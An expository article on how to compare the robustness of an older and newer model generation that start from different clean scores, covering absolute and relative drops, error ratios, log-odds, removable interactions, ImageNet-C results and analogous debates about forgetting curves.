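# Comparing the robustness of model generations that start from different baselines

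## The problem: two models, two starting points

A machine-learning model is robust to the extent that it keeps working on inputs its makers did not anticipate, such as a photograph taken in fog, a question with a misspelt word, or a prompt written to make it fail. Researchers usually measure robustness by running the same test with the original inputs and again with altered ones, and seeing how far the score falls. This is simple for a single model, but comparing an older model with its successor is harder. The successor often starts from a higher score, so there is more than one valid way to state how much each model has lost.

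In an invented example, an older model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and its score falls to 45% when an attacker alters the questions. A newer model from the same developer falls from 90% to 72% on the same test under the same attack. The older model looks more robust because it lost 15 points and the newer one lost 18. But the older model lost a quarter of its starting score, compared with a fifth for the newer one, so the newer model may be more robust. For someone who just needs a model to use under attack, the newer one is also the better choice, because it still scores 72% compared with 45%.

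| | Older model | Newer model | Better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 60% | 90% | newer |
| Attacked score | 45% | 72% | newer |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 18 points | older |
| Relative drop | 25% | 20% | newer |

People can accept the arithmetic and still reasonably disagree about which of these figures should be called robustness, and whether any of them is evidence about how the newer model is built.

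### The two scores and the two drops

A model's clean score, or baseline, is its score on a test with unaltered inputs. Its attacked score is its score on the same test after someone has attacked or otherwise perturbed the inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls these standard (or clean) accuracy and adversarial accuracy, where accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. It also reports gaps between the clean scores of two different models, one with a defence against attack and one without, so readers of this literature have to check which two scores a "gap" compares.

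The absolute drop, which some studies call absolute drift, is the clean score minus the attacked score. It is measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Writing "fell by 20%" instead would be ambiguous. For a model that started at 90%, it could mean a fall to 70%, which is 20 percentage points, or a fall to 72%, which is 20% of 90.

The relative drop is the absolute drop as a share of the clean score:

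relative drop = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

This relative drop is 15/60, or 25%, for the older model and 18/90, or 20%, for the newer one. Papers also call it the performance drop rate or the robustness degradation ratio. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), a paper on models that learn from networks of linked items, introduces it under another name and defends dividing by the clean score as a fair way to compare models whose clean scores differ. The formula alone does not make the comparison fair, because measuring the drop on another scale, such as log-odds, is equally reasonable and can reverse the ranking again.

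### What alters the inputs

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from tests with no enemy, even though the word "attack" suggests one. Three sources of altered inputs matter here, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

Deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for an input that makes a model fail, are the narrowest case. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The modification may be a pattern too faint for a person to notice in a photograph, or a string of odd characters at the end of a prompt.

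Random corruption, unlike an adversarial attack, is not designed to make a model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test of robustness to corruption from 15 types of damage to photographs, including noise, blur, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity. They distinguish corruption tests, which measure a model's average performance over many kinds of damage chosen without regard to the model, from adversarial tests, which measure its performance on the worst input that a tailored search can find within set limits.

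A system's average-case and worst-case performance can differ enormously. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random variations has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure and will very probably report that the system never fails, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it in an afternoon.

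Naturally changed data consist only of unmodified images, gathered separately from the original test set or under other conditions, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object or the same objects in unusual rooms. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines them this way and calls all other changes synthetic, including random noise and deliberate attacks. The score on the new set replaces the score under attack. A new set might be harder for everyone, including people, in which case a lower score would be weak evidence about the model. The paper therefore uses only sets whose labels people have thoroughly reviewed, on which an ideal classifier would lose almost no accuracy.

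### How hard the attacker tries

An attacked score means little without the attack strength, which is how much the attacker may change or how often the attacker may try. For images, researchers commonly fix a budget, such as a cap on how much any pixel may change. For text, the limit may be the number of edited words or attempts. Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to state these limits as part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker who can read a model's parameters is much stronger than one who can only send it questions and see the answers.

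Giving two models the same budget is not enough to make the test equal. Suppose the attacker in the running example found the altered questions by trial and error on the older model, then reused them unchanged on the newer one. The attack would be fitted to the older model's weaknesses but not to the newer one's. The newer model's loss of 18 points would then be a minimum, because an attacker who searched for new questions against it, and kept the old ones as a fallback, would do at least as well.

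An adaptive attack is one designed or searched for against the particular model under test. Carlini and colleagues made the case for using adaptive attacks to test defences. They point out that existing attacks come with settings that suited earlier defences and may work badly against a new one, so surviving them is weak evidence of robustness. Vassilev and colleagues pass on similar advice from later researchers. The same reasoning applies to a new model, whether or not anyone has added a defence to it.

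### Attack success rate

Some attackers want something other than a wrong answer. A jailbreak, for instance, is a prompt meant to get a language model to comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse. For such attacks, researchers tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Unlike with accuracy, a lower rate is better.

The rate can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a share of. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that jailbreak studies usually count attack goals rather than single attacks. A goal might be to get instructions for building a phishing website, and a study may count it as met if any one of many tries succeeds. In their example, a prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. A study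 that allows one try would therefore report a rate of 1%, while one that allows 392 would report 98% for the same prompt and model.

Attack success rates also have starting points. A model will comply with some of the requests it is supposed to refuse even when a user asks without any trick, and jailbreak studies often report that share as a baseline. If a newer model has a lower baseline than its predecessor, comparing their rates under attack presents the same problem as comparing test scores, except that lower attack success rates are better.

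In ordinary tests, the choice of denominator is less obvious but can still reverse a result. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count an attack only when the model got the original input right. In the running example, suppose the attack made some right answers wrong but no wrong answers right, and succeeded on 15% of all questions against the older model and 18% against the newer one. Counting only the questions each model had originally answered correctly, it succeeded on 25% against the older model and 20% against the newer one. Two researchers could publish opposite rankings from the same answers, and both could call their figure the attack success rate.

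### Three meanings of "more robust"

Published definitions of robustness differ, and more measurement will not reconcile them. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) traces the differences mainly to what people want the word to capture. Asking which of two models is more robust can mean any of three things.

Asking which model is more robust may mean asking which works better under attack. Someone who has to put one of the two into service needs to know this, and can find out by comparing their scores under attack. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) records a similar definition of robustness, as the capacity to keep accuracy high under a wide range of conditions. How high it must be depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on how to assess robustness under the European Union's AI Act, says that less loss is tolerable where the risks are greater, as in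 clinical decisions. If a service needs 70% of its answers to be right, the newer model in the example still qualifies under attack, while the older one fell short even before the attack.

Asking which model is more robust may mean asking which one loses more of its original performance. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines robustness this way, as the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbation. This measures stability, and the more stable model can still have the lower score under attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that an image classifier whose accuracy declines gradually may still make more errors on corrupted images than one whose accuracy declines steeply, if the second made few errors to begin with. In the running example, the answer also depends on how the loss is measured, because the older model loses fewer points but a larger share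 of its original score.

The question may also be which design resists attack better, which researchers and engineers ask when they are deciding what to build next. This is a causal question, so answering it requires estimating what would have happened if the two models had differed only in their design. Neither the attacked scores nor the drops provide that estimate. Taori and colleagues treat the clean score as a confounder because it moves together with the score under changed conditions and can be mistaken for robustness. To separate the two, they propose measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's score under changed conditions exceeds what its clean score predicts. But even a model that scores higher than predicted may do so for reasons other than its design.

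### A generation is more than an architecture

Architecture is the design of the network: how many layers it has, how they connect, and how it relates one part of the input to another. A generation is one release in a line of models. People often use the two words interchangeably in casual talk ("the new architecture is more fragile"), although a new release usually changes several things at once.

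DeepSeek-V4, a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a fair example of how much can change between generations. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new models' architecture differs from that of the V3 line in its attention mechanism, which determines which earlier words bear on the next one, and in the connections between layers. DeepSeek also adopted a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training, and trained the models on more than 32 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. In post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into one model. The larger V4 model uses more parameters for each token than V3.2 did, and the smaller one uses fewer. If a V4 model lost more points under some attack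 than its predecessor, any one or several of these differences might be the reason.

A new generation may also keep the same architecture. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has the same architecture as Qwen2, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), but its training text grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens. Any difference in robustness between the two must therefore come from something other than architecture. Meta did change the architecture slightly for Llama 3, but the review *LLMs4All* (2025) attributes the model's gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better, more varied data and larger-scale training.

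Version numbers don't reliably show how much the architecture changed between models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a reworked architecture, with 40 layers split into an encoder half and a decoder half and a new arrangement of attention, even though the version number rose only from 4 to 4.1. A larger step, such as from 2 to 2.5, can leave the architecture unchanged.

How well outsiders can separate these influences depends on what the developer releases. Many developers release little beyond the finished model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of language models whose developers also released what they call the model flow, which includes every stage of training, the data, and the intermediate versions saved along the way. This material lets researchers at least see at which stage a weakness appeared.

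A system's responses also depend on its settings, which according to Chouldechova and colleagues include its system prompt, the randomness of its word choice, and the maximum length of its answers. Even two tests of the same release can therefore give different results if their settings differ.

Researchers can attribute a difference between models to architecture only if they hold everything else constant. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares network designs using the same training text, data order, random seed, tokenizer, number and width of layers, and evaluation procedure for all models of a given size. It also compares them before post-training, because a difference that appeared afterwards could come from the data or aims of that stage. Developers preparing a commercial release have no reason to work under these restrictions, because their goal is a better model and they welcome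 any change that helps.

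## How the measures of degradation work and when they disagree

In the running example, the older model lost fewer points (15 against 18), but the newer one lost a smaller share of its score (20% against 25%). Whether the two measures disagree depends only on the ratio of the models' drops and the ratio of their clean scores.

### When points and shares disagree

Write C for a model's clean score and D for its absolute drop. Suppose that the newer model has the higher clean score and that both models lose something. By the absolute drop, the older model is more robust if the newer one lost more points, which means that D_new / D_old is above 1. By the relative drop, the newer model is more robust if D_new / C_new is smaller than D_old / C_old. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by C_new / D_old turns it into D_new / D_old < C_new / C_old. So the absolute drop favours the older model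 and the relative drop the newer one exactly when

1 < D_new / D_old < C_new / C_old

In the example, the ratio of the drops is 18/15, or 1.2, and the ratio of the clean scores is 90/60, or 1.5, so the condition holds.

A model that starts higher and loses fewer points always loses a smaller share of its score too, so the opposite disagreement cannot occur. Researchers who report only relative drops will therefore call the model with the higher baseline more robust at least as often as those who report drops in points.

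Inside this band the newer model also has the higher attacked score, because the attacked score is the clean score multiplied by the share the model keeps, and the newer model has the larger value of both. If its loss is beyond the band, the newer model has lost more by either measure, but it can still score higher under attack if the loss is not too far beyond. The table keeps the older model's fall from 60% to 45% fixed and varies how much the newer model loses from 90%.

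| Points lost by the newer model | Better absolute drop | Better relative drop | Better attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | newer | newer | newer |
| 15 to 22.5 | older | newer | newer |
| 22.5 to 45 | older | older | newer |
| Over 45 | older | older | older |

The range of losses over which the measures disagree widens with the gap between the baselines. If the newer model had started at 65%, the measures would disagree only if it lost between 15 and 16.25 points. For two models with nearly equal clean scores, the choice of measure hardly matters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that ResNet-101x1, a convolutional network, scored 78.0% on clean photographs and 50.2% on corrupted ones, while ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, scored 76.5% and 49.3%. The two are nearly tied on both measures, since the ResNet lost 27.8 points and the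 transformer 27.2, and each lost about 35.6% of its clean score.

### Counting failures instead of successes

Dividing by the clean score treats right answers as the thing to count, but one can just as well count wrong ones. Published robustness measures do both. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) uses a retention rate, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones, or one minus the relative drop. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of image classifiers for pathology, divides the error rate on corrupted images by the error rate on clean ones:

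error ratio = (100% − attacked score) / (100% − clean score)

The retention rate in the running example is 75% for the older model and 80% for the newer one, so the newer model looks more robust. The error ratio reverses this ranking. The older model's error rate grows from 40% to 55%, a factor of about 1.4, while the newer model's grows from 10% to 28%, a factor of 2.8.

The reversal comes entirely from the denominators. When accuracy falls by 18 points, the error rate rises by 18 points, but one measure divides that change by clean accuracy and the other divides it by the clean error rate. A model with a high clean score has a large first denominator and a small second one. The newer model's 18-point change is therefore 20% of its clean accuracy of 90% and 180% of its clean error rate of 10%.

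The newer model does better on the error ratio only if D_new / D_old is below (100% − C_new) / (100% − C_old). In the example, that limit is 10/40, or 0.25, so the newer model would have to lose less than 3.75 points where the older model lost 15. It does better on the share of successes lost if it loses less than 22.5 points. If it loses between 3.75 and 22.5 points, the two ratios rank the models in opposite orders.

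Either count can be the right one, depending on the purpose. If a company pays staff to correct wrong answers, an attack would nearly triple their workload with the newer model and increase it by just over a third with the older one. They would still have fewer errors to correct with the newer model, 28 per hundred questions instead of 55.

### Log-odds and Cohen's h

Two other measures give the same size of drop whether one counts successes or failures. The log-odds drop compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. With the clean score C and the attacked score A written as fractions,

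log-odds drop = ln(C / (1 − C)) − ln(A / (1 − A))

The attack reduces the older model's odds from 1.5 to 0.82, a factor of 1.83, and the newer model's from 9 to 2.57, a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.61 and 1.25, so by this measure the newer model lost about twice as much.

The log-odds drop combines the two ways of counting, because its formula can be rewritten as the sum of ln(C/A), which rises with the share of successes lost, and the logarithm of the error ratio. These two parts are 0.29 and 0.32 for the older model, and 0.22 and 1.03 for the newer one, so most of the newer model's drop comes from the growth in its errors.

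Cohen's h is a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√C) − 2 arcsin(√A)

Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, though less than log-odds do, so that at a given sample size, equal differences in h are about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale. The drop in h is 0.30 for the older model and 0.47 for the newer one.

Each of these measures ranks models by clean score minus attacked score, after converting both scores to some scale. This includes the relative drop, because ranking models by the share of their clean score they lost gives the same order as ranking them by the fall in ln(p).

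| Measure | Scale for a score p | Older model | Newer model | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | p | 15 points | 18 points | older |
| Relative drop | ln(p) | 25% | 20% | newer |
| Error ratio | −ln(1 − p) | 1.4 | 2.8 | older |
| Log-odds drop | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.61 | 1.25 | older |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin(√p) | 0.30 | 0.47 | older |

The older model looks more robust on four of the five scales, but that count doesn't settle which model is more robust, because anyone could add more scales that favor either one.

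Dividing by a model's baseline accuracy or error takes the baseline out of the comparison only if damage is proportional to the quantity one divides by. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), on models that answer questions about pictures, argues for using a relative difference in errors because a plain difference depends on the model's base accuracy and a relative one does not. But suppose an attack lowers every model's log-odds of answering correctly by exactly 1. A model that starts at 60% accuracy falls to about 36%, and one that starts at 90% falls to about 77%. The attack was equally strong on the log-odds scale, yet the relative drops in accuracy are 41% and 15%, and the error ratios are 1.6 and 2.3. The first model looks less robust by relative drop, and the second looks less robust by error ratio.

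### Which disagreements a change of scale can remove

Experimental psychologists faced this problem when they asked whether people forget faster in one condition than in another when the two groups start from different levels of recall. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why the answer often depends on the measurement scale. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The claim that a newer model loses more under attack than an older one describes an interaction between model and attack.

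Loftus imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. In one condition, recall is lower at both delays and falls further between them. A researcher can safely conclude that memory is worse in that condition and that it declines with time, but not that people forget faster there. The share of items recalled is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information, which is unobserved, and nobody knows the curve that relates the two. Loftus drew four possible curves, all rising. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one eliminated it, and one reversed it.

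Only interactions that reverse the order of scores survive every such change of scale. If the newer model scores higher than the older one on clean inputs but lower on attacked ones, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can undo that. The same holds if an attack lowers one model's score and raises the other's. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call these interactions nonremovable and those without a reversal removable. They add a borderline class for plotted lines that meet without crossing, as when an attack reduces both models to the same score. Such a case counts as nonremovable only if the two scores are truly equal, and a test too hard for both models is poor evidence of that.

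The running example contains no crossing, since the newer model is ahead both with and without the attack, so there must be a scale on which both models lose the same amount. One such scale raises each score, as a fraction, to the power 0.58, and on it both models lose 0.114. There is no reason to prefer this scale, but because it exists, the four scores alone are not enough to show that either model is more fragile.

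Comparing drops in points can also mislead. Wagenmakers and colleagues borrow an example from Loftus about a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the driver starts at 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if the driver starts at 60 km/h. Similarly, two models that each lose 15 points may have lost different amounts on another scale.

A researcher who knows something about the curve can conclude more. Loftus showed that under diminishing returns, where each further step in a model's underlying ability adds fewer points than the last, two lines that spread apart towards higher scores must also spread apart in underlying ability. In the running example, the models are 27 points apart under attack and 30 points apart without it, so under diminishing returns the newer model lost more ability. The relative drop gives the opposite ranking because it corresponds to a curve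 on which each step of ability multiplies the score by a fixed factor and so adds more points than the last. That pattern cannot continue all the way to 100%. Diminishing returns may not hold over the whole range either. Many tests could plausibly have an S-shaped curve, with the largest gains in the middle, and for those Loftus found that only crossings are safe to interpret.

This argument has less force for someone who cares about the score for its own sake. Loftus assumed that a measurement is interesting only for what it reflects about a theory, but a company that loses money on every wrong answer does not need a theory. For that company, "the newer model loses three more points" is a true and useful statement. Inferring from it that "the newer model is more fragile" is a problem, because that is a claim about a property of the model. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that this kind of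 inference is easy to make in their own field. They classified 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, about half of them by eye, and counted only four as nonremovable. They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a questionnaire about invented experiments, and only four identified the removable interaction as removable.

With three models and three levels of attack, we can apply a further check that Loftus describes, called double cancellation, which can sometimes settle what four scores cannot. The example scores below are Loftus's invented numbers, with models and attacks in place of his unnamed factors.

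| | No attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Model Q | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Model P | 55% | 35% | 10% |

The three models rank in the same order at every level of attack. R under medium attack beats Q without attack, and Q under strong attack beats P under medium attack. If there were a scale on which a given level of attack lowered every model's score by the same amount, R under strong attack would also beat P without attack. But R scores 50% and P scores 55%, so no change of scale can make the three models equally robust. With real scores, one also has to allow for chance variation. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) presents a statistical procedure for testing whether an interaction is removable, and attributes researchers' limited use of Loftus's ideas to the lack of such a procedure.

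### AlexNet and ResNet-50 on corrupted photographs

A comparison of two generations of image classifier shows how much a conclusion can depend on the scale used to measure degradation. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, on ImageNet-C, their set of corrupted (not attacked) photographs. Both networks were trained only on clean images.

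They summarised the results in two numbers. The first, the mean corruption error or mCE, compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. For each type of corruption c,

CE(c) = the network's average error over the five severities / AlexNet's average error over the same five

The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how hard each type of damage is, since fog, for instance, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mCE does not use clean error, so it is another form of attacked score and measures which network works better on damaged images.

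The relative mCE is meant to capture decline. It subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

relative CE(c) = (the network's average error under c − its clean error) / (AlexNet's average error under c − its clean error)

The relative mCE is also an average over the 15 types of corruption. Despite its name, it uses absolute drops, because its numerator is the number of points the network loses. A relative mCE above 100 means that, on average across the types, the network lost more points than AlexNet.

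ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from higher accuracy, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed". In the caption of their chart, they wrote that the relative mCE values suggest a decline.

This conclusion can be tested against other measures by calculating each network's average accuracy on the corrupted images. The paper gives AlexNet's error for each type of corruption, which averages 78.9%, and ResNet-50's error as a percentage of AlexNet's. Multiplying the two for each type and averaging the results gives ResNet-50 an average error of 61.0%. The rows marked "calculated" below use this arithmetic and are not published results. Because the paper rounds ResNet-50's values to whole numbers, the calculated averages could be off by a few tenths of a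 point.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% | published |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 | published |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 | published |
| Clean score | 56.5% | 76.1% | calculated |
| Average corrupted score | 21.1% | 39.0% | calculated |
| Absolute drop | 35.4 points | 37.1 points | calculated |
| Relative drop | 63% | 49% | calculated |
| Log-odds drop | 1.58 | 1.61 | calculated |
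| Error ratio | 1.8 | 2.6 | calculated |

The conclusion holds when the drop is measured in percentage points. ResNet-50 lost 37 points and AlexNet lost 35, which agrees with the published relative mCE of 105. The conclusion also holds on the log-odds scale, where the two drops are so close that rounding could account for much of the difference. But it fails when the drop is measured as a share of the clean score. AlexNet lost almost two-thirds of its right answers and ResNet-50 lost about half, which is a large improvement. Measuring the growth in errors instead shows a large deterioration, since ResNet-50's errors grew by a factor of 2.6 and AlexNet's by 1.8.

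The pair falls inside the band of disagreement, since the ratio of the drops is about 1.05 and the ratio of the clean scores is about 1.35. ResNet-50 was ahead on both clean and corrupted images, so the difference in decline is removable in Loftus's sense. "Barely changed" therefore fairly describes the fall in points or in log-odds. Hendrycks and Dietterich's phrase "in itself" suggests a finding that doesn't depend on the scale, which cannot be established from these averages.

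The average also hides large differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50 lost fewer points than AlexNet under five of the 15 types, including brightness (a relative error of 62) and fog (79). It lost more under the other ten, with the highest relative errors for elastic distortion (146), which stretches parts of the image, and JPEG compression (132). How much each type counts depends on the reference network, here AlexNet. AlexNet lost about 17 points under JPEG compression but 45 under Gaussian noise, so a point lost to compression raises a network's relative mCE more than twice as much as a point lost to noise. A different reference network could therefore give a different average.

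Other networks in the same study provide stronger evidence, because their order relative to ResNet-50 changes between clean and corrupted images. DenseNet-121, in which layers pass their output to many later layers, had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE, the paper's weighted average of error on corrupted images (73.4 against 76.7). No rescaling of accuracy removes this crossing. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once, the Multigrid network and MSDNet, show the same pattern, each with a clean error of 24.6% and an mCE of about 73. These networks therefore withstand this mix of corruptions better than ResNet-50, whether degradation is measured in points, shares or log-odds.

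All these networks are now old, and later ones do far better on the same test. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) reached an mCE of 22.0 by letting a network adapt to the corrupted images, without labels, during the test. They describe this as approaching performance on clean images, where their baseline had an 11.6% error. But the two figures are on different scales, because the mCE divides by AlexNet's errors. An mCE of 22 corresponds to an average error of roughly 17%.

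*DINOv3* (2025) reports that the DINOv3 image model, which was trained without human labels, scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, with a clean accuracy of 88.4%. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1 and 87.3%. SigLIP 2, a model trained on images with text, had a higher clean accuracy than DINOv3 (89.1%) but a much worse corruption score (30.0). These two models again swap order between clean and corrupted images, and rescaling the scores would not change that. The comparison can't identify the cause, because the models learned from very different data.

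### What "relative" can mean

"Relative" has three common meanings in this literature. The relative drop is the share of its clean score that a model loses. The relative mCE divides a model's drop by the drop of a reference model. Relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues use alongside their trend lines, is the accuracy under changed conditions that a model gains from an intervention, such as a new training method. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

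Papers also use the word "relative" for other quantities. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) uses the abbreviation rCE for Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison with a reference model. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* uses it for a model's corrupted error divided by its own clean error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) defines "Relative mCE" as corrupted error minus clean error, which is the absolute drop in accuracy. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) calls the ordinary mCE a measure of absolute robustness, although mCE also divides a model's errors by AlexNet's.

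ResNet-50's "relative" loss of accuracy on ImageNet-C could mean any of four figures, and they lead to different comparisons with AlexNet. ResNet-50 loses 49% of its clean accuracy, which makes it look more robust than AlexNet. It looks slightly less robust if the loss is measured in percentage points (37) or on a scale where AlexNet's loss is 100 (105). It looks much less robust if its error on corrupted images is divided by its error on clean ones (2.6).

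## What a fall from a high starting point implies

A fall from 90% to 72% is hard to judge without some idea of how far to expect a model to fall from 90%. That depends on how the attack changes the model's answers, and two simple mathematical models of an attack give opposite predictions.

### Fixed-share and fixed-shift models

In the fixed-share model, an attack eliminates the same fraction of every model's right answers. This would happen if the attacker made a random quarter of the questions unreadable, so that no model could answer them. A model that starts at 60% would then lose 15 points and one that starts at 90% would lose 22.5, only because it had more right answers to lose.

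In the fixed-shift model, an attack lowers every model's log-odds of a right answer by the same amount. A shift of 1, as in the earlier log-odds example, lowers a 60% score by about 24 points, a 90% score by 13, and a 95% score by 7.5. Each question can be pictured as having a margin, which is how far the model is from getting it wrong. The attack cuts every margin equally, but a model that scores 95% has many questions with margins large enough that its answers stay right. A model with a high start loses less than one in the middle of the range, but so does a model with a low start. A model that starts at 20% loses about 12 points under the same shift, because it has few right answers to lose.

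Memory researchers have developed a model closely related to this second one. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) assumes that people recall an item only while its strength in memory is above a threshold, and that strengths vary across items, for instance along a bell curve. If all the strengths decline steadily, the score falls slowly while the weak tail of the distribution crosses the threshold, quickly while the middle crosses, and slowly again at the end. To test the first part of this pattern, 99 people learned word pairs, and the analysis included only the pairs they got right on an initial test. The results supported the prediction that losses from such a high start speed up as the delay grows.

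The spread of the margins, or how far answers are above or below the threshold, matters as well as their average. Suppose two models both score 90% and their margins follow bell curves, but the second model's curve has half the mean and half the spread of the first's. An attack that lowers every margin by the same amount and takes the first model down to 78% would take the second down to 61%. The clean scores don't show this difference because they only count the answers above the threshold.

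In the running example, the older model's fall from 60% to 45% can be used to estimate the strength of the attack. If the attack removes a fixed share of a model's score, that share is 25%, and the newer model should fall from 90% to 67.5%. If it lowers log-odds by a fixed amount, that amount is 0.61, and the newer model should fall only to about 83%. It actually fell to 72%. This 18-point loss is 4.5 points smaller than expected under the fixed-share assumption and about 11 points larger than expected under the fixed-shift assumption. It would be a sign of special fragility only under the fixed-shift assumption.

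To tell the two apart, a tester needs scores at several attack strengths. Suppose three increasingly strong attacks lower the older model's score to 45%, 30% and 15%. If the two models are equally robust, the newer one should score as follows.

| Older model's score | Newer model, fixed share | Newer model, fixed shift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no attack) | 90% | 90% |
| 45% | 67.5% | 83% |
| 30% | 45% | 72% |
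| 15% | 22.5% | 51% |

Under the fixed-share model, the newer model always scores one and a half times as high as the older one. Under the fixed-shift model, the newer model's odds of a right answer are always six times the older one's. Scores that matched one column in every row would be good evidence for the model behind that column. If they matched neither, the attack might work in some third way, or one of the models might really be more robust, and the table isn't enough to tell which.

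### Do people who learn more forget faster?

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s over a version of this problem in which scores fall over time instead of under attack. People who study a list more times start with a higher score, and the question is whether they then forget at a different rate.

In 1983, Slamecka and McElree tested this by having volunteers study words, word pairs or sentences either a few times or more often, then testing them after 30 seconds, one day and five days (described in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues, 2022). Extra study raised the starting score, but afterwards the groups lost items at about the same pace. Slamecka and McElree concluded that forgetting does not depend on how much people have learned. According to the review *Measuring forgetting*, they also argued that researchers need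 not bring two groups to the same starting level before comparing them.

Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, answered with an analogy from physics. Two chunks of radioactive material weigh 10 and 20 units and decay by the same exponential law. Each loses 63% in a day, which is 6.3 units for the smaller chunk and 12.6 for the larger. A physicist who compared units lost would conclude that large chunks decay faster. That would describe the losses accurately, but it would miss that both chunks decay at the same proportional rate by the same process.

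Loftus asked how long each group takes to fall from one given score to another. He didn't compare the share of its score each group lost, as the analogy seems to recommend, because recall scores, unlike weights, have the scale problem he had described in 1978. The 20-unit chunk takes 0.69 days to shrink to 10 units, and from then on it shrinks exactly as the smaller chunk did from the start. Likewise, if extra learning only gives people a head start, their forgetting curve should be a copy of the other group's curve, moved to the right. Loftus called such curves horizontally parallel. Rescaling the scores moves both curves up or down together but doesn't change the horizontal distances between them.

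By this test, people who had learned more forgot more slowly. In data from 1929, people who had practised a list for one and a half times as many trials as they needed to learn it took 3.0 days to fall from 4.65 remembered items to 2.05. People who had practised for twice as many trials took 4.1 days. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments, but acknowledged that the choice between the two definitions was probably a matter of taste.

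According to Rivera-Lares and colleagues, Slamecka replied that the horizontal method compares memories of different ages. If one group starts at ten items and the other at eight, the comparison begins when the first group has dropped to eight, and by then its memories are older. An old psychological law holds that the older of two equally strong memories fades more slowly. The better-trained group might therefore look more resistant to forgetting simply because its memories had aged.

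Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, thought that the two sides were describing different things under one name. He drew two invented curves, one falling from 10 remembered items towards a lasting 4 and the other from 5 towards a lasting 1:

higher curve = 4 + 6e^(−T/2)

lower curve = 1 + 4e^(−T/2)

Here T is time. The higher curve always loses items one and a half times as fast as the lower one. In any given period, both curves lose the same share of the items that will eventually be forgotten (six on the higher curve, four on the lower). The higher curve takes longer to fall through any range of scores that both pass through. For example, it takes 1.39 units of time to fall from 5 items to 4.5, while the lower curve takes 0.27. More learning therefore leads to faster, equal or slower forgetting, depending on how the speed of forgetting is defined. Wixted said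 that these conclusions do not conflict, and that agreement among them would not make any one of them more certain.

Later experiments haven't ended the argument. Rivera-Lares and colleagues showed people 36 sentences two, four or six times and tested a different third of the sentences at each delay, so that one test would not serve as practice for the next. Across four experiments, they found that the number of repetitions had no reliable effect on forgetting, apart from differences they attributed to scores too low to fall further.

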